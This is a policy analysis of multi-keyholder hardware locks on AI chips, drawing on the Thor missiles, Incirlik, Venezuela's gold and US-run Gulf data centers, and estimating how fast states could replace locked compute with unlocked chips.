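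An American company that runs a computing site abroad is already somewhat like a foreign keyholder. Washington could order it to stop serving a customer, and the host government might struggle to run the site without the company's staff and software. Many countries therefore already live with part of the dependence that a foreign key would create, and the large American-controlled projects in the Gulf go further. The United States has not accepted anything comparable over its own computing, so foreign keys would matter most there, and its government has the least experience of depending on them.

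### Thor missiles in Britain

Between 1959 and 1963, Britain had 60 American-designed Thor nuclear missiles that it could not launch alone. The Royal Air Force owned and crewed the missiles, while the United States kept control of the warheads. According to Harrington Museum's *THOR IN THE UNITED KINGDOM*, the British crew would receive a coded order from the prime minister, and an American officer at the site would receive a separate one from the president. The British key started the launch sequence and the American key armed the warhead. Both keys were needed (a 2-of-2 rule), so either government could prevent a launch. Prime Minister Harold Macmillan told Parliament in 1957 that the Americans would have "negative control."

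Twigge and Scott (2000), in *The Other Other Missiles of October*, show how the wish for speed weakened the arrangement. The first plan was to store the warheads separately, but the missiles would then have taken 24 to 57 hours to prepare, compared with 15 minutes if the warheads were attached. British intelligence expected only 24 hours' warning of a heavy Soviet attack, so in May 1960 the decision was made to attach them. The American secretary of state had been warned in a memorandum that the firing key would then be the only real American control. Operators of an AI cluster would be similarly tempted to give up slow safeguards, such as human review of each license, whenever delay became expensive.

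In 1960 a British officer accidentally armed a Thor missile by leaning on the American keyway, and engineers had to correct the fault in every Thor. Another officer recalled that finding ways around the dual keys was "a game we all played," apparently to improve the system. Twigge and Scott think British crews could perhaps have armed the missiles without American consent in a crisis, but they consider it almost inconceivable that the Americans could have overridden the British veto, because only one American took part in each launch. The government that occupied the site had the stronger veto. A cryptographic lock reduces this advantage because being near the chip does not let anyone forge a signature, but the occupier still has all the time and access it needs to tamper with the chip.

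During the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, the head of Britain's bomber force had 59 of the 60 Thor missiles made ready, apparently without consulting the Americans. American officers at the bases would have known, but their key controlled only the final step. A government with a locked cluster could likewise load its models and data and test its software on ordinary servers, and then need only one license to begin.

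Neither government is known to have tried to override the other. Britain decided in July 1962 to retire the missiles, and the last left service in August 1963. The dual-key arrangement lasted until then, but the two governments were close allies who wanted much the same thing. Its survival is therefore weak evidence of how well keys held abroad would restrain a government determined to get around them.

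### American bombs at Incirlik

The coup attempt in Turkey in July 2016 was a harder test, because the government had reason to distrust people at Incirlik, a base in the south of the country where the United States stored nuclear bombs. *U.S. Nuclear Weapons in Turkey* (Woolf, 2016) cites unofficial reports of about 50 bombs there. The Belfer Center quotes Mark Fitzpatrick of the International Institute for Strategic Studies as saying that the base's Turkish commander had used assets there to refuel the jets that bombed parliament.

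The government responded by closing the airspace, cutting the base's power and arresting the commander. Local authorities also stopped movement on and off the base, according to DW's *Turkey's Incirlik air base 'sealed off'* (2016). Power returned on July 22, after about six days. Before then, backup generators had allowed American aircraft to resume flights against the Islamic State, as Air & Space Forces Association's *Power Back at Incirlik, Life Returns to Normal* reported.

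The bombs stayed in underground vaults inside a perimeter guarded by American troops, and they reportedly had code locks (permissive action links). Nobody is known to have tried to take them, and Turkey had no aircraft equipped to deliver them. The episode therefore didn't test the locks, but it does show how easily a host can interrupt a foreign-controlled site without touching them. A large AI cluster would be more vulnerable than an air base because its normal operation needs far more electricity than emergency generators can usually supply for days at a time.

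Woolf explains that the vaults and code locks are meant to delay an intruder while security forces regain control. Most experts judged the bombs secure on that basis. Foreign keyholders for an AI cluster would have no troops at the site and probably none on the way, so their locks might have to hold for months until courts, voters or other governments could act.

### Venezuela's gold in London

Venezuela has spent more than six years trying to recover gold from the Bank of England. Britain recognized the opposition leader Juan Guaidó as interim president in 2019, although Nicolás Maduro still ran the country. Both men's appointees claimed the gold. In 2021 Britain's Supreme Court held that courts must accept the British government's choice of whom to recognize, and in 2022 a lower court ruled for Guaidó's side. Guaidó never governed, and his allies dissolved his interim government soon afterward.

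The gold stayed frozen even after American forces captured Maduro in January 2026. The Financial Times reported that Venezuela was close to a deal to move it (The Jerusalem Post, *Venezuela seeks to transfer disputed UK gold reserves to New York*). But in October the interim president, Delcy Rodríguez, was still demanding it back and accusing the bank of theft (Jamaica Observer (2026), *Venezuelan leader demands Bank of England return gold*). By then the 31 tonnes were worth about $4 billion, roughly twice their value when the court ruled in 2022 (Martinez (2026), *Venezuela Gold Doubles in Value in London*). At the end of November the court decision still barred Venezuela from the gold, and a senior British official was due to visit to discuss it (Rojas (2026), *Alto funcionario británico vendrá por asunto del oro*).

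Venezuela's gold in London is the best of the three precedents for holding keys abroad. The government in Caracas controlled the police, the army and the domestic courts throughout, but could not use them to move any of the gold. A key held abroad could be just as far out of the home government's reach. The comparison is imperfect because Britain had good reason to resist a government it did not recognize, while an ally of the home government might be much more willing to cooperate.

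The case also shows a danger of foreign control, because the custodian's government decided who was entitled to act for Venezuela, and Venezuelans had no vote in that decision. After a disputed election or a coup, two people might each claim to be the president whose requests should be signed. A British keyholder would be under strong pressure to follow the British government's view. The freeze also outlasted both rival governments. The gold doubled in value during the dispute, but AI chips would be mostly obsolete after six years.

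### The sovereignty objection

Critics could object that a country that needs foreigners' permission to run computers on its own soil has given up part of its sovereignty. The state could not simply withdraw, as it could from a treaty, because the lock is built into the chips and it would have to replace them. Foreign keyholders would be as unelected as private ones at home, and to review military or intelligence work they would have to see secrets that the government hides from its own citizens. Without that access, they would be voting without the information they needed.

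Foreign governments could also coerce the keyholders in their own countries. Suppose three of the five keys are in one foreign country, whose government can make each keyholder there withhold a signature with probability 0.9, and each of the other two with probability 0.1. That government could then shut the cluster down with probability 0.78, the same chance that the home government had of running it with three keys at home. It might use this power in a trade dispute, or in a war when the cluster was helping to run air defenses. It would have this leverage every day, even if nobody at home ever attempted a power grab.

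This objection is hard to answer for a state that expects war with a country that holds its keys, or with that country's allies. It is also a practical obstacle to adoption. Hegseth would not accept a veto from an American vendor, so his successors are unlikely to accept one from a foreign university. A government planning to abuse the cluster would make the same argument, and outsiders might be unable to tell whether its fear of war was sincere.

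### Reciprocal vetoes

One possible check is for countries to hold keys to each other's chips. Aarne and Petrie describe a mutual veto in which each bloc of states can disable much of the others' AI compute. They do not expect states to use it often. It would mainly give lagging states leverage to make leading ones slow down or share technology. A country that shut down its rival's clusters could expect the same in return, which should discourage frivolous vetoes.

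However, this deterrent depends on both sides having similar amounts to lose. If Europe and the United States held blocking keys to each other's clusters, Europe could disable about 15 times as much AI compute as it put at risk. This would favor Europe, though the United States could offset some of the imbalance through its data center operators. A reciprocal arrangement looks more realistic between the United States and China, but they trust each other much less.

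Aarne and Petrie also offer a simple model of whether two rivals would keep to an agreement to restrain AI development. Count the value of keeping the agreement as 1 and the value of losing the race or suffering a catastrophe as 0. Let W be the value of winning the race, c the chance that an unrestrained race ends in catastrophe, and q the chance that the first side to defect would win if there is no catastrophe. Each side does better to stay in the agreement if

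W(1 − c)q < 1

If winning is worth 1.5 times as much as the agreement and the first state to defect would win 75 percent of the time, staying in the agreement is better as long as the chance of catastrophe is above about 11 percent. The model treats each state as a single actor, but a leader who expects to lose an election, and perhaps go to prison, may care more about staying in office than about the balance of power between states. Foreign keys are supposed to stop such a leader, but a reciprocal shutdown that hurt his country more than him would not deter him much.

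### Narrower vetoes and a guaranteed minimum

Aarne and Petrie suggest instead limiting the mutual veto, so that foreign keyholders could block only training runs that push the frontier, or much larger deployments of existing models. Research chips might need foreign approval, while chips that serve hospitals and businesses would run under standing rules that prevented their use for research. A foreign government could then delay the next model but could not switch off services people already relied on. Aarne and Petrie warn that this would be harder to build than a simple veto over the chips.

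The narrower veto removes much of the sovereignty objection, but it can fail to cover the uses that threaten a democracy. A government that wanted to search everyone's messages for opponents could run an existing model on chips outside the veto. Keyholders could extend the veto to political surveillance, but they would then have to review individual jobs, and foreigners would again be asking to see the host state's secrets.

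A guaranteed minimum of permitted computing would also limit the damage from a refusal. Aarne and Petrie compare it to a bill of rights. Small clusters could always run anything, and certain approved workloads, such as running a model the parties had agreed was safe, would stay permitted forever. If the keyholders refused to sign, the chips would fall back to this minimum instead of stopping. Foreign keyholders would then have less leverage, and states might accept a majority vote on new rules instead of insisting on their own veto.

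They expect the minimum to be very difficult to build into early versions of the hardware. They think that even with the minimum, major states would refuse to be shut out of frontier research indefinitely. A usurper could also use the minimum, so whoever sets it would have to decide in advance how much computing to leave to a government they no longer trusted.

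## US-controlled data centers in the UAE and Saudi Arabia

American companies already supply and run AI data centers in the Gulf. These projects are the closest existing example of one state having leverage over another's compute. The chips are not known to have multi-keyholder locks, so American control depends on export rules, contracts, staff and spare parts.

### What exists now

In May 2025 the presidents of the United States and the United Arab Emirates unveiled a planned 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. The builder is the Emirati AI company G42, and the computing is reserved for large American cloud companies and other approved providers, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026) reports that G42 is controlled by Sheikh Tahnoun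 bin Zayed, the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother. A company friendly to the UAE government therefore controls the site even before any seizure.

The first part of the campus is Stargate UAE, a $30 billion, 1-gigawatt cluster. OpenAI and Oracle will operate it, according to mohamedbinzayed.ae's *Global tech alliance launches Stargate UAE* (2025). In *Introducing Stargate UAE*, OpenAI promised 200 megawatts in 2026. On November 17, IT Business Net's *Abu Dhabi’s 1 GW AI Campus Needs More Power* (2026) still described that capacity as due that year.

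Microsoft has been running AI chips in the UAE for longer. In November 2025 it reported having the equivalent of 21,500 Nvidia A100 chips there and licenses to ship the equivalent of 60,400 more. The additional chips are a much faster model, so the actual number is far smaller. Microsoft also owns a $1.5 billion stake in G42.

In Saudi Arabia the central company is Humain, which belongs to the kingdom's Public Investment Fund. Nexithon Technologies' *Saudi Arabia Finances the Grid Before the GPUs* (2026) reports that Aramco, the state oil company, holds 49 percent of Humain. American firms there are mostly suppliers and customers. Systems with chips from the American company AMD went live by the end of August, according to TradeArabia's *AMD, Cisco and HUMAIN expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026), and they serve Humain's own customers. In October Humain announced up to 84 megawatts of Nvidia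 capacity, including 50 megawatts for an unnamed American customer, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026).

| Project | Who has the site | Who operates it | Running | Planned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stargate UAE | G42 | OpenAI and Oracle | None announced by mid-November 2026 | 200 MW in 2026, then 1 GW |
| Microsoft in the UAE | Microsoft | Microsoft | 21,500 A100 equivalents in late 2025 | 60,400 more under license |
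| Humain | Humain | Humain | AMD systems | More than 6 GW in total |

The 6-gigawatt figure, from Al-Eqtisadiah's *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب* (2026), is an ambition, and the financing so far falls well short of it. In November a Saudi state fund agreed to lend Humain up to $667 million, which covers chips for about 25 megawatts and grid connections for up to 1 gigawatt.

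Humain expects its 84 megawatts to power about 27,000 chips, according to EconoTimes' *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA* (2026). At that ratio, the first 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE would hold about 64,000 chips.

### What the export licenses require

The United States approved the Gulf deals in May 2025 but released the chips slowly. Microsoft got its license in September. In November, G42 and Humain each received permission to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, enough for roughly 110 megawatts at Humain's ratio of chips to power. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* makes the approvals conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements" but doesn't list them. The department's export-control bureau monitors compliance.

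Microsoft says it consulted both governments before signing a binding agreement with G42 that covers physical security, cybersecurity, export controls and checks on customers' identities. These rules are meant to keep chips and models away from China and from thieves, but a host government that had decided to break with Washington could ignore them.

The license requirement has since weakened. On July 10, 2026, the Commerce Department let the UAE government and approved companies import advanced chips without individual licenses, according to *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips* (Freifeld, 2026). The approved companies include G42 and American companies operating in the UAE. The department cited the UAE's help during the war with Iran. The rule did not extend this exemption to Saudi Arabia.

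The rule also promised favorable review of chip shipments involving MGX, an investment firm that the UAE backs. *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026) notes that MGX had used a digital currency from a Trump family-affiliated company for a $2 billion investment. Senator Elizabeth Warren objected and asked for the commerce secretary to testify. Whatever the motive for the rule, US leverage is useful only if the officials who hold it want to use it, and Gulf money gives them reasons not to.

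### Which American levers reach installed chips

The export license, Washington's best-known means of control, can stop future shipments of chips but has no effect on those already installed in Abu Dhabi. American rules also forbid people to use or service equipment they know was exported unlawfully, but this deters only those who fear American courts.

The available means of controlling installed chips depend on the operator. The effects in the table are mostly inferred, because neither government has published a plan for a dispute.

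| American lever | Chips already installed | Future supply |
|---|---|---|
| Export licenses | No direct effect | Can stop it |
| Operator's staff | Disruption until the host finds replacements | Harder to set up new chips |
| Remote access and accounts | Probably stops organized work for days or weeks | None |
| Software updates | Little at first; faults and security holes accumulate | New chips may need new software |
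| Replacement parts | Slow decline | Can stop it |
| Access to American models | Ends those services, but the chips can run other models | None |

OpenAI and Oracle would have people and software inside Stargate UAE. At Humain's own sites in Saudi Arabia, the Saudi government already controls the operator, so the United States would have little leverage beyond withholding parts, updates and new chips. Washington could therefore exert pressure most quickly on the projects with the most American involvement.

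### What the host can do

The host government controls the territory and the police, so it can enter a data center and arrest the staff or keep them from leaving. Its own courts would decide whether that was lawful. Microsoft alone had almost 1,000 employees and related staff in the UAE in late 2025.

The host state also controls the electricity. At full capacity, the Abu Dhabi campus could use power equal to a quarter of the country's current demand, according to Zanon (2026), in *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*. Cutting off the campus would free that power for homes and factories, so a forced shutdown might harm the host less than it first appears. In Saudi Arabia, the loans to Humain pay for far more grid capacity than chips. Nexithon Technologies expects whoever controls the grid connection to set the terms for everyone who needs it.

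Investment gives the host country some influence inside the United States. The UAE agreed to invest in Stargate's American data centers in return for access to advanced technology, and it has promised to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States overall. Withholding that money might make an American president slower to retaliate, though it wouldn't affect whether the chips in Abu Dhabi run.

The host can also threaten to buy chips from China. The UAE gave up much of this option when it agreed to cut its AI ties with China, although it could reverse that decision. The threat is more useful before a break with the United States than after one, because a government that had just seized 64,000 American chips would need engineers who knew Nvidia's systems, and replacement chips from China would require different software.

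### A rupture, day by day

Suppose the first 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE are running when the Emirati government seizes the site over a dispute with Washington. Nothing like this has happened in the Gulf, so the steps below are inferences unless a comparable event is named.

In a hypothetical seizure, police would occupy the control room on the first morning. The police might meet no resistance, because G42 already has the buildings. Host governments have acted this quickly elsewhere, as Turkey did when it sealed off the base at Incirlik.

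Within hours, the operators disable their employees' accounts and any remote tools that assign work to the chips. No published document describes such a cutoff for a Gulf site. In the nearest documented case, Nexperia locked out its Chinese staff, and the Chinese unit said most operations were running again in three days. An AI cluster would probably take longer, since the host would have to rebuild the software that coordinates tens of thousands of chips. One to four weeks seems a fair guess if the host has good engineers, and longer otherwise.

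OpenAI would also stop serving its models to the Emirati government that day. Anthropic showed in June that a developer can withdraw a model worldwide within hours. But Microsoft says its chips in the UAE provide access to models from OpenAI and Anthropic, which suggests that some models' weights are already stored in the country. If Stargate UAE also stores weights locally, a host that got past the encryption could keep running any models it found. Otherwise it could download open models.

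By the end of the first week, foreign engineers have stopped work or are trying to leave. The evidence here, too, is about the projects' ordinary staffing. Microsoft's UAE workforce included nearly 100 engineers and people of 40 nationalities. Microsoft also says it has 1,400 local partner firms with nearly 45,000 professionals. Few of them will have run a frontier cluster, but the host would have some skilled people to draw on.

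By the second week, the Commerce Department stops shipments, probably with an "is informed" letter. This reduces how much the UAE can build next year but doesn't affect the computing power it has this month.

Spare parts would run short over the following months. At the fault rate of Meta's Llama 3 cluster, the host would lose fewer than 6,000 of its 64,000 chips in a year, though an inexperienced crew working in desert heat might lose more. Pumps, power equipment and network switches would also fail, but the host could buy many of these elsewhere.

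The known controls might keep seized chips idle for a few weeks and then make them gradually less useful. The strongest deterrents to seizure are outside the data center. American troops use Al Dhafra Air Base, which is near the Stargate site and has been attacked by Iran. If the Emirati government seized the cluster, it would risk its military relationship with the United States in order to gain some computers. That risk may be why the arrangement works at all, but it would be a much weaker deterrent if the UAE had found another protector.

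### What a lock would add

With seven-day operating licenses, seized chips would stop working within a week unless the host's engineers could break the locks. Washington would consider this a large improvement over its present means of control, but Abu Dhabi might see it as paying $30 billion for something a foreign government can switch off.

The United States and the UAE might both accept a 2-of-3 rule in which each holds a key and a country they both trust holds the third. The UAE could not run the chips alone after seizing them, nor could the United States shut them down by itself during a trade dispute. The UAE could still cut the power. The third keyholder is the weak point because Washington could probably pressure it more effectively than Abu Dhabi could.

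The best time to negotiate such a rule is while the host still needs permission for each shipment. The July rule removed much of that bargaining power in the UAE.

### Iran's attacks in 2026

A state that neither owns the site nor supplies the chips can also end everyone's control over the chips by attacking the site. On March 1, 2026, Iranian drones damaged three Amazon Web Services data centers, two in the UAE and one in Bahrain. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) relays Amazon's account that the strikes damaged the structures, interrupted the power and triggered fire suppression systems, whose water caused further damage. Iranian state media claimed that Iran had hit the Bahrain site because the site supported American military and intelligence operations. Reuters reported that Amazon's cloud services in the region were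 still disrupted in September, more than six months after the strikes.

These were cloud facilities rather than frontier AI clusters, but Stargate UAE was an explicit target too. In April, Iran's armed forces released a video with a map of Stargate's supposed location and the caption "Nothing stays hidden from our sight." Two people familiar with the project confirmed to Reuters that the site is near Al Dhafra.

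Reuters' sources say the UAE is redesigning the campus as a network of sites around the country, with some buildings underground and the most sensitive data, such as military data, possibly stored inside mountains. The plans include interceptors and jamming equipment. The first phase would go ahead with some changes. G42 says only that work is progressing as planned and that it continuously reviews the details.

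Multi-keyholder control does not protect data centers from drone strikes, and in a war it could make the damage worse. If strikes cut the cables that carry new licenses, locked chips at undamaged sites would stop working when their old licenses ran out, perhaps while the host country needed them for air defense. A Gulf state at risk of attack would therefore have good reason to demand licenses that last for months. But those licenses would also let it use seized chips for months without the keyholders' approval.

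### The case for building in the Gulf

The main argument for building in the Gulf is electricity. In late 2024 the newsletter Transformer cited a forecast from the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that AI data centers worldwide would need 130 more gigawatts by 2030, while total American generating capacity was likely to grow by only 30. Gulf states build power plants quickly and have money to invest. Brookings adds that some American counties have halted new data centers, but also notes that the United States still connects them to power faster than most countries.

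OpenAI estimates that up to half the world's population lives within 2,000 miles of Abu Dhabi, so a cluster there can send answers to those users faster. Models can be trained almost anywhere because no user is waiting for a response.

Supporters also argue that Gulf states will get AI compute from somebody, and that if the United States refuses, they may turn to China, leaving Washington with no leverage. Tim Fist, who co-wrote the Institute for Progress report, told Transformer that supplying chips on conditions could lead to a "chips-for-peace-style" system, in which countries accept oversight in return for access. This is the most attractive version of the case, and it depends on the conditions staying in force after the chips arrive.

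### The case against

Opponents worry most about theft. Konstantin Pilz, a semiconductor researcher, told Transformer that it would be "a lot easier" for China to steal models trained abroad, partly because American intelligence agencies would be less able to investigate. A host could also rent its chips to Chinese users remotely.

Brookings warns that the United States could become dependent on a country that hosts many of its data centers. Because data centers are expensive to relocate, the host could threaten to disrupt them to influence American policy. Brookings cautiously compares this to the world's reliance on Taiwan for advanced chips, and warns that the United States might have to promise military protection to clusters it could not do without. The March attacks showed that an agreement with the host cannot guarantee a data center's physical safety.

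Brookings therefore asks which work should go to which countries, which seems the right question. If a host seized a site that served last year's models to ordinary customers, the United States would lose some chips and revenue. If it seized a site where a developer was training its next model, the host might obtain that model, and a later embargo could not undo the loss.

### Trump's threat to tax data centers abroad

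On November 20, 2026, President Trump took a much harder line than his administration had in July. He told reporters, "We're not going to allow companies to build data centers in other countries," then said they could but would face "a tremendous tax." His reason was that China would otherwise take all of them (Daly and Cooper, 2026, *US tech companies that build AI data centers in other countries*).

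Trump gave no details of his proposed tax on US companies that build data centers abroad, and had not yet told his own officials about it. *Trump says he will tax US companies that build data centres abroad* (Stan, 2026) reports that his one example was an unnamed company's plan to build in Finland, and that none of the White House releases that day set out a policy. It is unclear whether he meant to include the Gulf projects, which he had helped to launch 18 months earlier. Companies may also find it hard to build in the US. *Trump Defends Data Centers, Threatens to Tax Companies* (Rainey, 2026) notes that many voters in that month's midterm elections were hostile to new data centers.

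The tax could weaken American control in the Gulf, depending on how officials wrote it. G42, which is building the Abu Dhabi campus, can now import Nvidia's chips without a license. If a tax drove OpenAI and Oracle out, the UAE could keep building with its own operators. The United States could still stop future shipments, but it would have given up the staff, accounts and software it could use to disrupt the chips already there.

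## How long it takes to rebuild with unlocked hardware

A government that cannot get the signatures can leave the locked chips idle and assemble an equal amount of unlocked hardware. No state is known to have replaced a locked AI cluster, so these replacement-time estimates combine a simple formula with data on chip production and construction. A state can also try to break the locks while it rebuilds, so the locks delay it only until one of these efforts succeeds.

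### A simple model

Let G be the governed compute the state cannot use, U the unlocked compute it can already use, and r the new unlocked compute it obtains each month. If r stays constant, the replacement time in months is

T = (G − U)/r

Suppose G = 1, U = 0.2 and r = 0.1. The state then needs 0.8 units of new compute, which takes 8 months to add at 0.1 units a month. If U is at least as large as G, the state does not have to wait.

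In practice the supply of chips grows. If r grows continuously at a monthly rate g, the formula becomes

T = (1/g) ln(1 + g(G − U)/r)

With g = 0.07, or 7 percent a month, the wait falls to about 6.4 months. Recent growth has been slightly faster. *AI chips*, from the research institute Epoch AI, reports that the computing power of newly sold chips has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. That is about 8 percent a month, which doubles supply every nine months.

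### Finding a site

The state also needs a building with power and cooling. It can build one while it collects chips, so rebuilding takes as long as the slower of the two tasks, plus the time to install the last servers.

Building a data center usually takes longer than collecting the chips. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate how long a major data center typically takes from project approval to running chips: 22 months in the UAE, 24 in the United States, 34 in the United Kingdom, 40 in South Korea and 42 in Germany. These figures leave out the initial search for land and permits. OpenAI was faster in Abilene, Texas, where it powered up the first 147 megawatts of its site in 13 months, but that is still about twice the 6.4 months needed to collect the chips in the example.

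A state that has seized the locked cluster can avoid this wait by replacing the locked servers with new ones in the same building. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, a profile of a Chinese data center, allows three months to equip a finished building with AI servers. If workers installed each delivery as it arrived, most of that time would overlap with the wait for chips. The total in the example would be between 6.4 and 9.4 months, instead of two years or more.

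Some new servers need liquid cooling that an older building may lack. But if the new chips are more efficient, the same power connection will support more computing. Nvidia claims its Rubin chips deliver 5.4 times as much performance per megawatt as the previous generation. A host state that can buy the latest chips could therefore end up with a more powerful cluster than the one it seized.

### How fast factories can supply chips

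Analysts compare different chips by converting them into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s with the same rated computing power. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia will produce 5.9 million AI chips in 2026, equal to 23 million H100-equivalents. In addition, Google's partner Broadcom shipped about 2 million H100-equivalents of Google's chips in the third quarter, twice as much as in the second.

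Governments would struggle to increase the total quickly, because two stages of production have little spare capacity. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, which manufacturers make by stacking memory chips, and advanced packaging, which joins the memory to the processor. Epoch AI finds that four American chip designers (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used over 90 percent of the world's supply of both in 2025, measured by value.

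TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer, calls its version of this packaging CoWoS. Its chief executive described CoWoS capacity as "extremely tight" in July (Wang, 2026, *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion*). In September, capacity was still short for both CoWoS and TSMC's most advanced processes for making the processors themselves (Chen, 2026, *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight*).

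TSMC is expanding its packaging capacity, which *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (AsiaAI.FYI, 2026), a newsletter summary of Taiwanese reporting, puts at about 130,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026 and 260,000 by 2028. But new packaging equipment takes at least seven to nine months to arrive, according to *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027* (Chen, 2026). Memory is also slow, and Epoch AI assumes in its model that five months pass between starting a memory wafer and finishing the chip that uses it.

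If a government paid for extra capacity on the day it seized a cluster, it would wait nearly eight months for the first new machine to be running. Until then, it could raise r mainly by taking chips that other customers had ordered.

### How quickly a lock would spread

The unlocked stock U depends on how long manufacturers have been building the lock into chips. Petrie's embedded off-switch can only go into new generations of chips, so every chip already in use would stay unlocked.

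If total compute keeps growing 2.5-fold a year and every new chip has a lock, the unlocked share falls to 1/2.5, or 40 percent, after one year and to 16 percent after two. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* supports this rough estimate, since the last two years of shipments would make up a large majority of all AI compute even if chips never wore out.

The table shows what this means for a country that receives a constant share of world supply. Its government takes every new chip that arrives, aiming to replace all the country's locked compute. In one column, unlocked deliveries start immediately, which is possible only if manufacturers have kept an unlocked production line. In the other, they start after five months, roughly the minimum if factories have to start new wafers.

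| Years since all new chips carried locks | Unlocked share | Wait if unlocked deliveries start at once | Wait if they start after 5 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 2.4 months | 6.7 months |
| 2 | 16% | 6.8 months | 10 months |
| 3 | 6% | 8.2 months | 11 months |
| 5 | 1% | 8.9 months | 12 months |

The waits level off because total compute doubles about every nine months. Even if every existing chip were locked, nine months of unlocked deliveries would supply the same amount of compute. So while growth continues at this rate, a government that controls the country's entire new supply never has to wait much more than a year. If compute doubled every two years instead, the limit would be 24 months plus any factory delay.

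The unlocked share also falls much faster than the amount of unlocked compute. By January 2026 the world had more than 15 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*. Nvidia's 2026 output brings that to at least 38 million. If every chip sold from January 2027 had a lock, those 38 million would remain unlocked until they wore out or their owners retired them. Epoch AI puts a chip's typical life at three to six years. For most of that time, a state could use the unlocked chips for anything 2026 hardware can do, though it might fall behind rivals with newer ones.

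To reduce this stock, Aarne and Petrie suggest that an international body could take a census of unlocked chips, recall some to add locks, and inspect data centers so that nobody gathers the rest into a large cluster. They expect a census to find most of the chips, because a small number of large companies own them and already keep export records. But they concede that a government could influence companies to falsify those records. Inspections would also do little against a host state that was no longer trying to hide its actions.

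A firmware lock could probably reach many existing chips and shrink U quickly, but the state might then compel the chip maker to remove it.

### Three kinds of state

How long a state takes to rebuild depends mostly on where it gets its chips. The world's largest AI data center, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, is a useful reference point for G. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's site in Horinger has 81,000 H100-equivalents, or 7 percent of Colossus 2's computing power, which implies that Colossus 2 has about 1.2 million.

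The table shows how long three kinds of state would need to replace a locked cluster of that size if they started with no unlocked chips and supply stayed at recent rates. It leaves out factory delays and the time needed to prepare a site. The American rate assumes that the United States gets 72 percent of Nvidia's 2026 output, because Epoch AI estimates that 72 percent of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone there. The Chinese rate is Huawei's 2026 output, and the rate for a state with no chip industry is Epoch AI's central estimate of smuggling into China in 2025.

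| State | New supply per month, in H100-equivalents | Wait if the state gets all of it | Wait if it gets a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can order its chip designers to drop the locks (United States) | 1.4 million | Under 1 month | 9 months |
| Makes its own weaker chips (China) | 73,000 | 16 months | 14 years |
| Has no chip industry and must smuggle | 40,000 | 30 months | 25 years |

### The United States and its foreign factories

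The United States has the shortest wait because American companies design most of the world's AI chips and American customers buy most of them. The government could order the designers to omit the locks and, if the Defense Production Act is still in force, use it to have its own orders filled first. If the locks are in firmware, the government would hardly need new chips, because it could also order the designers to unlock the old ones.

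If the lock is in the silicon, the designer has to alter the chip and the factory has to start new wafers. Adding five months for production brings the minimum to about six months, even if the government takes every new chip. The government would more likely take only a fraction, since taking them all would deprive the American AI industry of new hardware. With a tenth of the supply, the wait is about 14 months, or slightly less if output grows.

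These estimates depend on factories outside the country, mainly TSMC's in Taiwan. Two of the three main makers of high-bandwidth memory are South Korean. TSMC also makes chips in Arizona, but AsiaAI.FYI treats it as an open question how many of them can be packaged there instead of in Taiwan.

An American president could therefore order Nvidia to submit an unlocked design but not order Taiwan to manufacture it. If Taiwan or South Korea had promised to produce only locked chips and kept that promise, r would fall close to zero and new chips would no longer be a way around the locks. Both would find it hard to refuse the United States, because Taiwan relies on it for protection against China and South Korea for protection against North Korea. Their refusal is most plausible if other major states back them or if many Americans regard the president's order as part of a coup.

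Aarne and Petrie suggest that states might divide the supply chain so that no country or bloc could make AI chips alone. They also propose locking some of the machines that make the guarantee processor, which enforces a chip's rules, to an approved design, so that an international representative would have to authorize any change. A similar lock on machines that make AI chips would help prevent a switch to unlocked designs, but it would have the weaknesses of any lock on equipment that a host state can seize.

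Broader figures can obscure the dependence on Taiwan. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* finds China 2.7 times as exposed to semiconductor supply shocks as the United States. But that estimate traces many kinds of chips through the economy, so it does not show how easily either country could replace its AI chips.

### China

China would not need foreign permission to leave the locks out of chips it designs and makes itself, but it would have difficulty making enough of them. Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, to make 1.5 million chips in 2026, with the combined computing power of 880,000 Nvidia H100s. That is less than 4 percent of Nvidia's total, because Huawei makes about a quarter as many chips and each is much less powerful.

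Even this rate may be hard to sustain. Chinese companies stockpiled more than 10 million stacks of foreign high-bandwidth memory before American export controls took effect in December 2024, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. About a third of Huawei's chips this year rely on stockpiled or smuggled memory. If Huawei had only Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory, its annual output would reach only about 1 million H100-equivalents by 2028. It could make more chips with ordinary memory, but those chips would move data more slowly.

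CFR, an American foreign policy think tank, calculates that 3 million Nvidia H200s would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. H200s have about the same raw computing power as H100s. If the United States sold China that many H200s with locks and later persuaded the keyholders to stop signing, Huawei would need about 41 months at its 2026 production rate to replace them. China's other chip designers could help, but they compete with Huawei for the same memory.

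Replacing the hardware would probably be harder than these figures suggest. Epoch AI describes the software for Chinese chips as bug-prone, poorly documented and unstable. When the Chinese company DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's chips, Huawei sent engineers to help, but DeepSeek still could not complete a training run and went back to Nvidia. Training on Chinese chips is possible but costs more.

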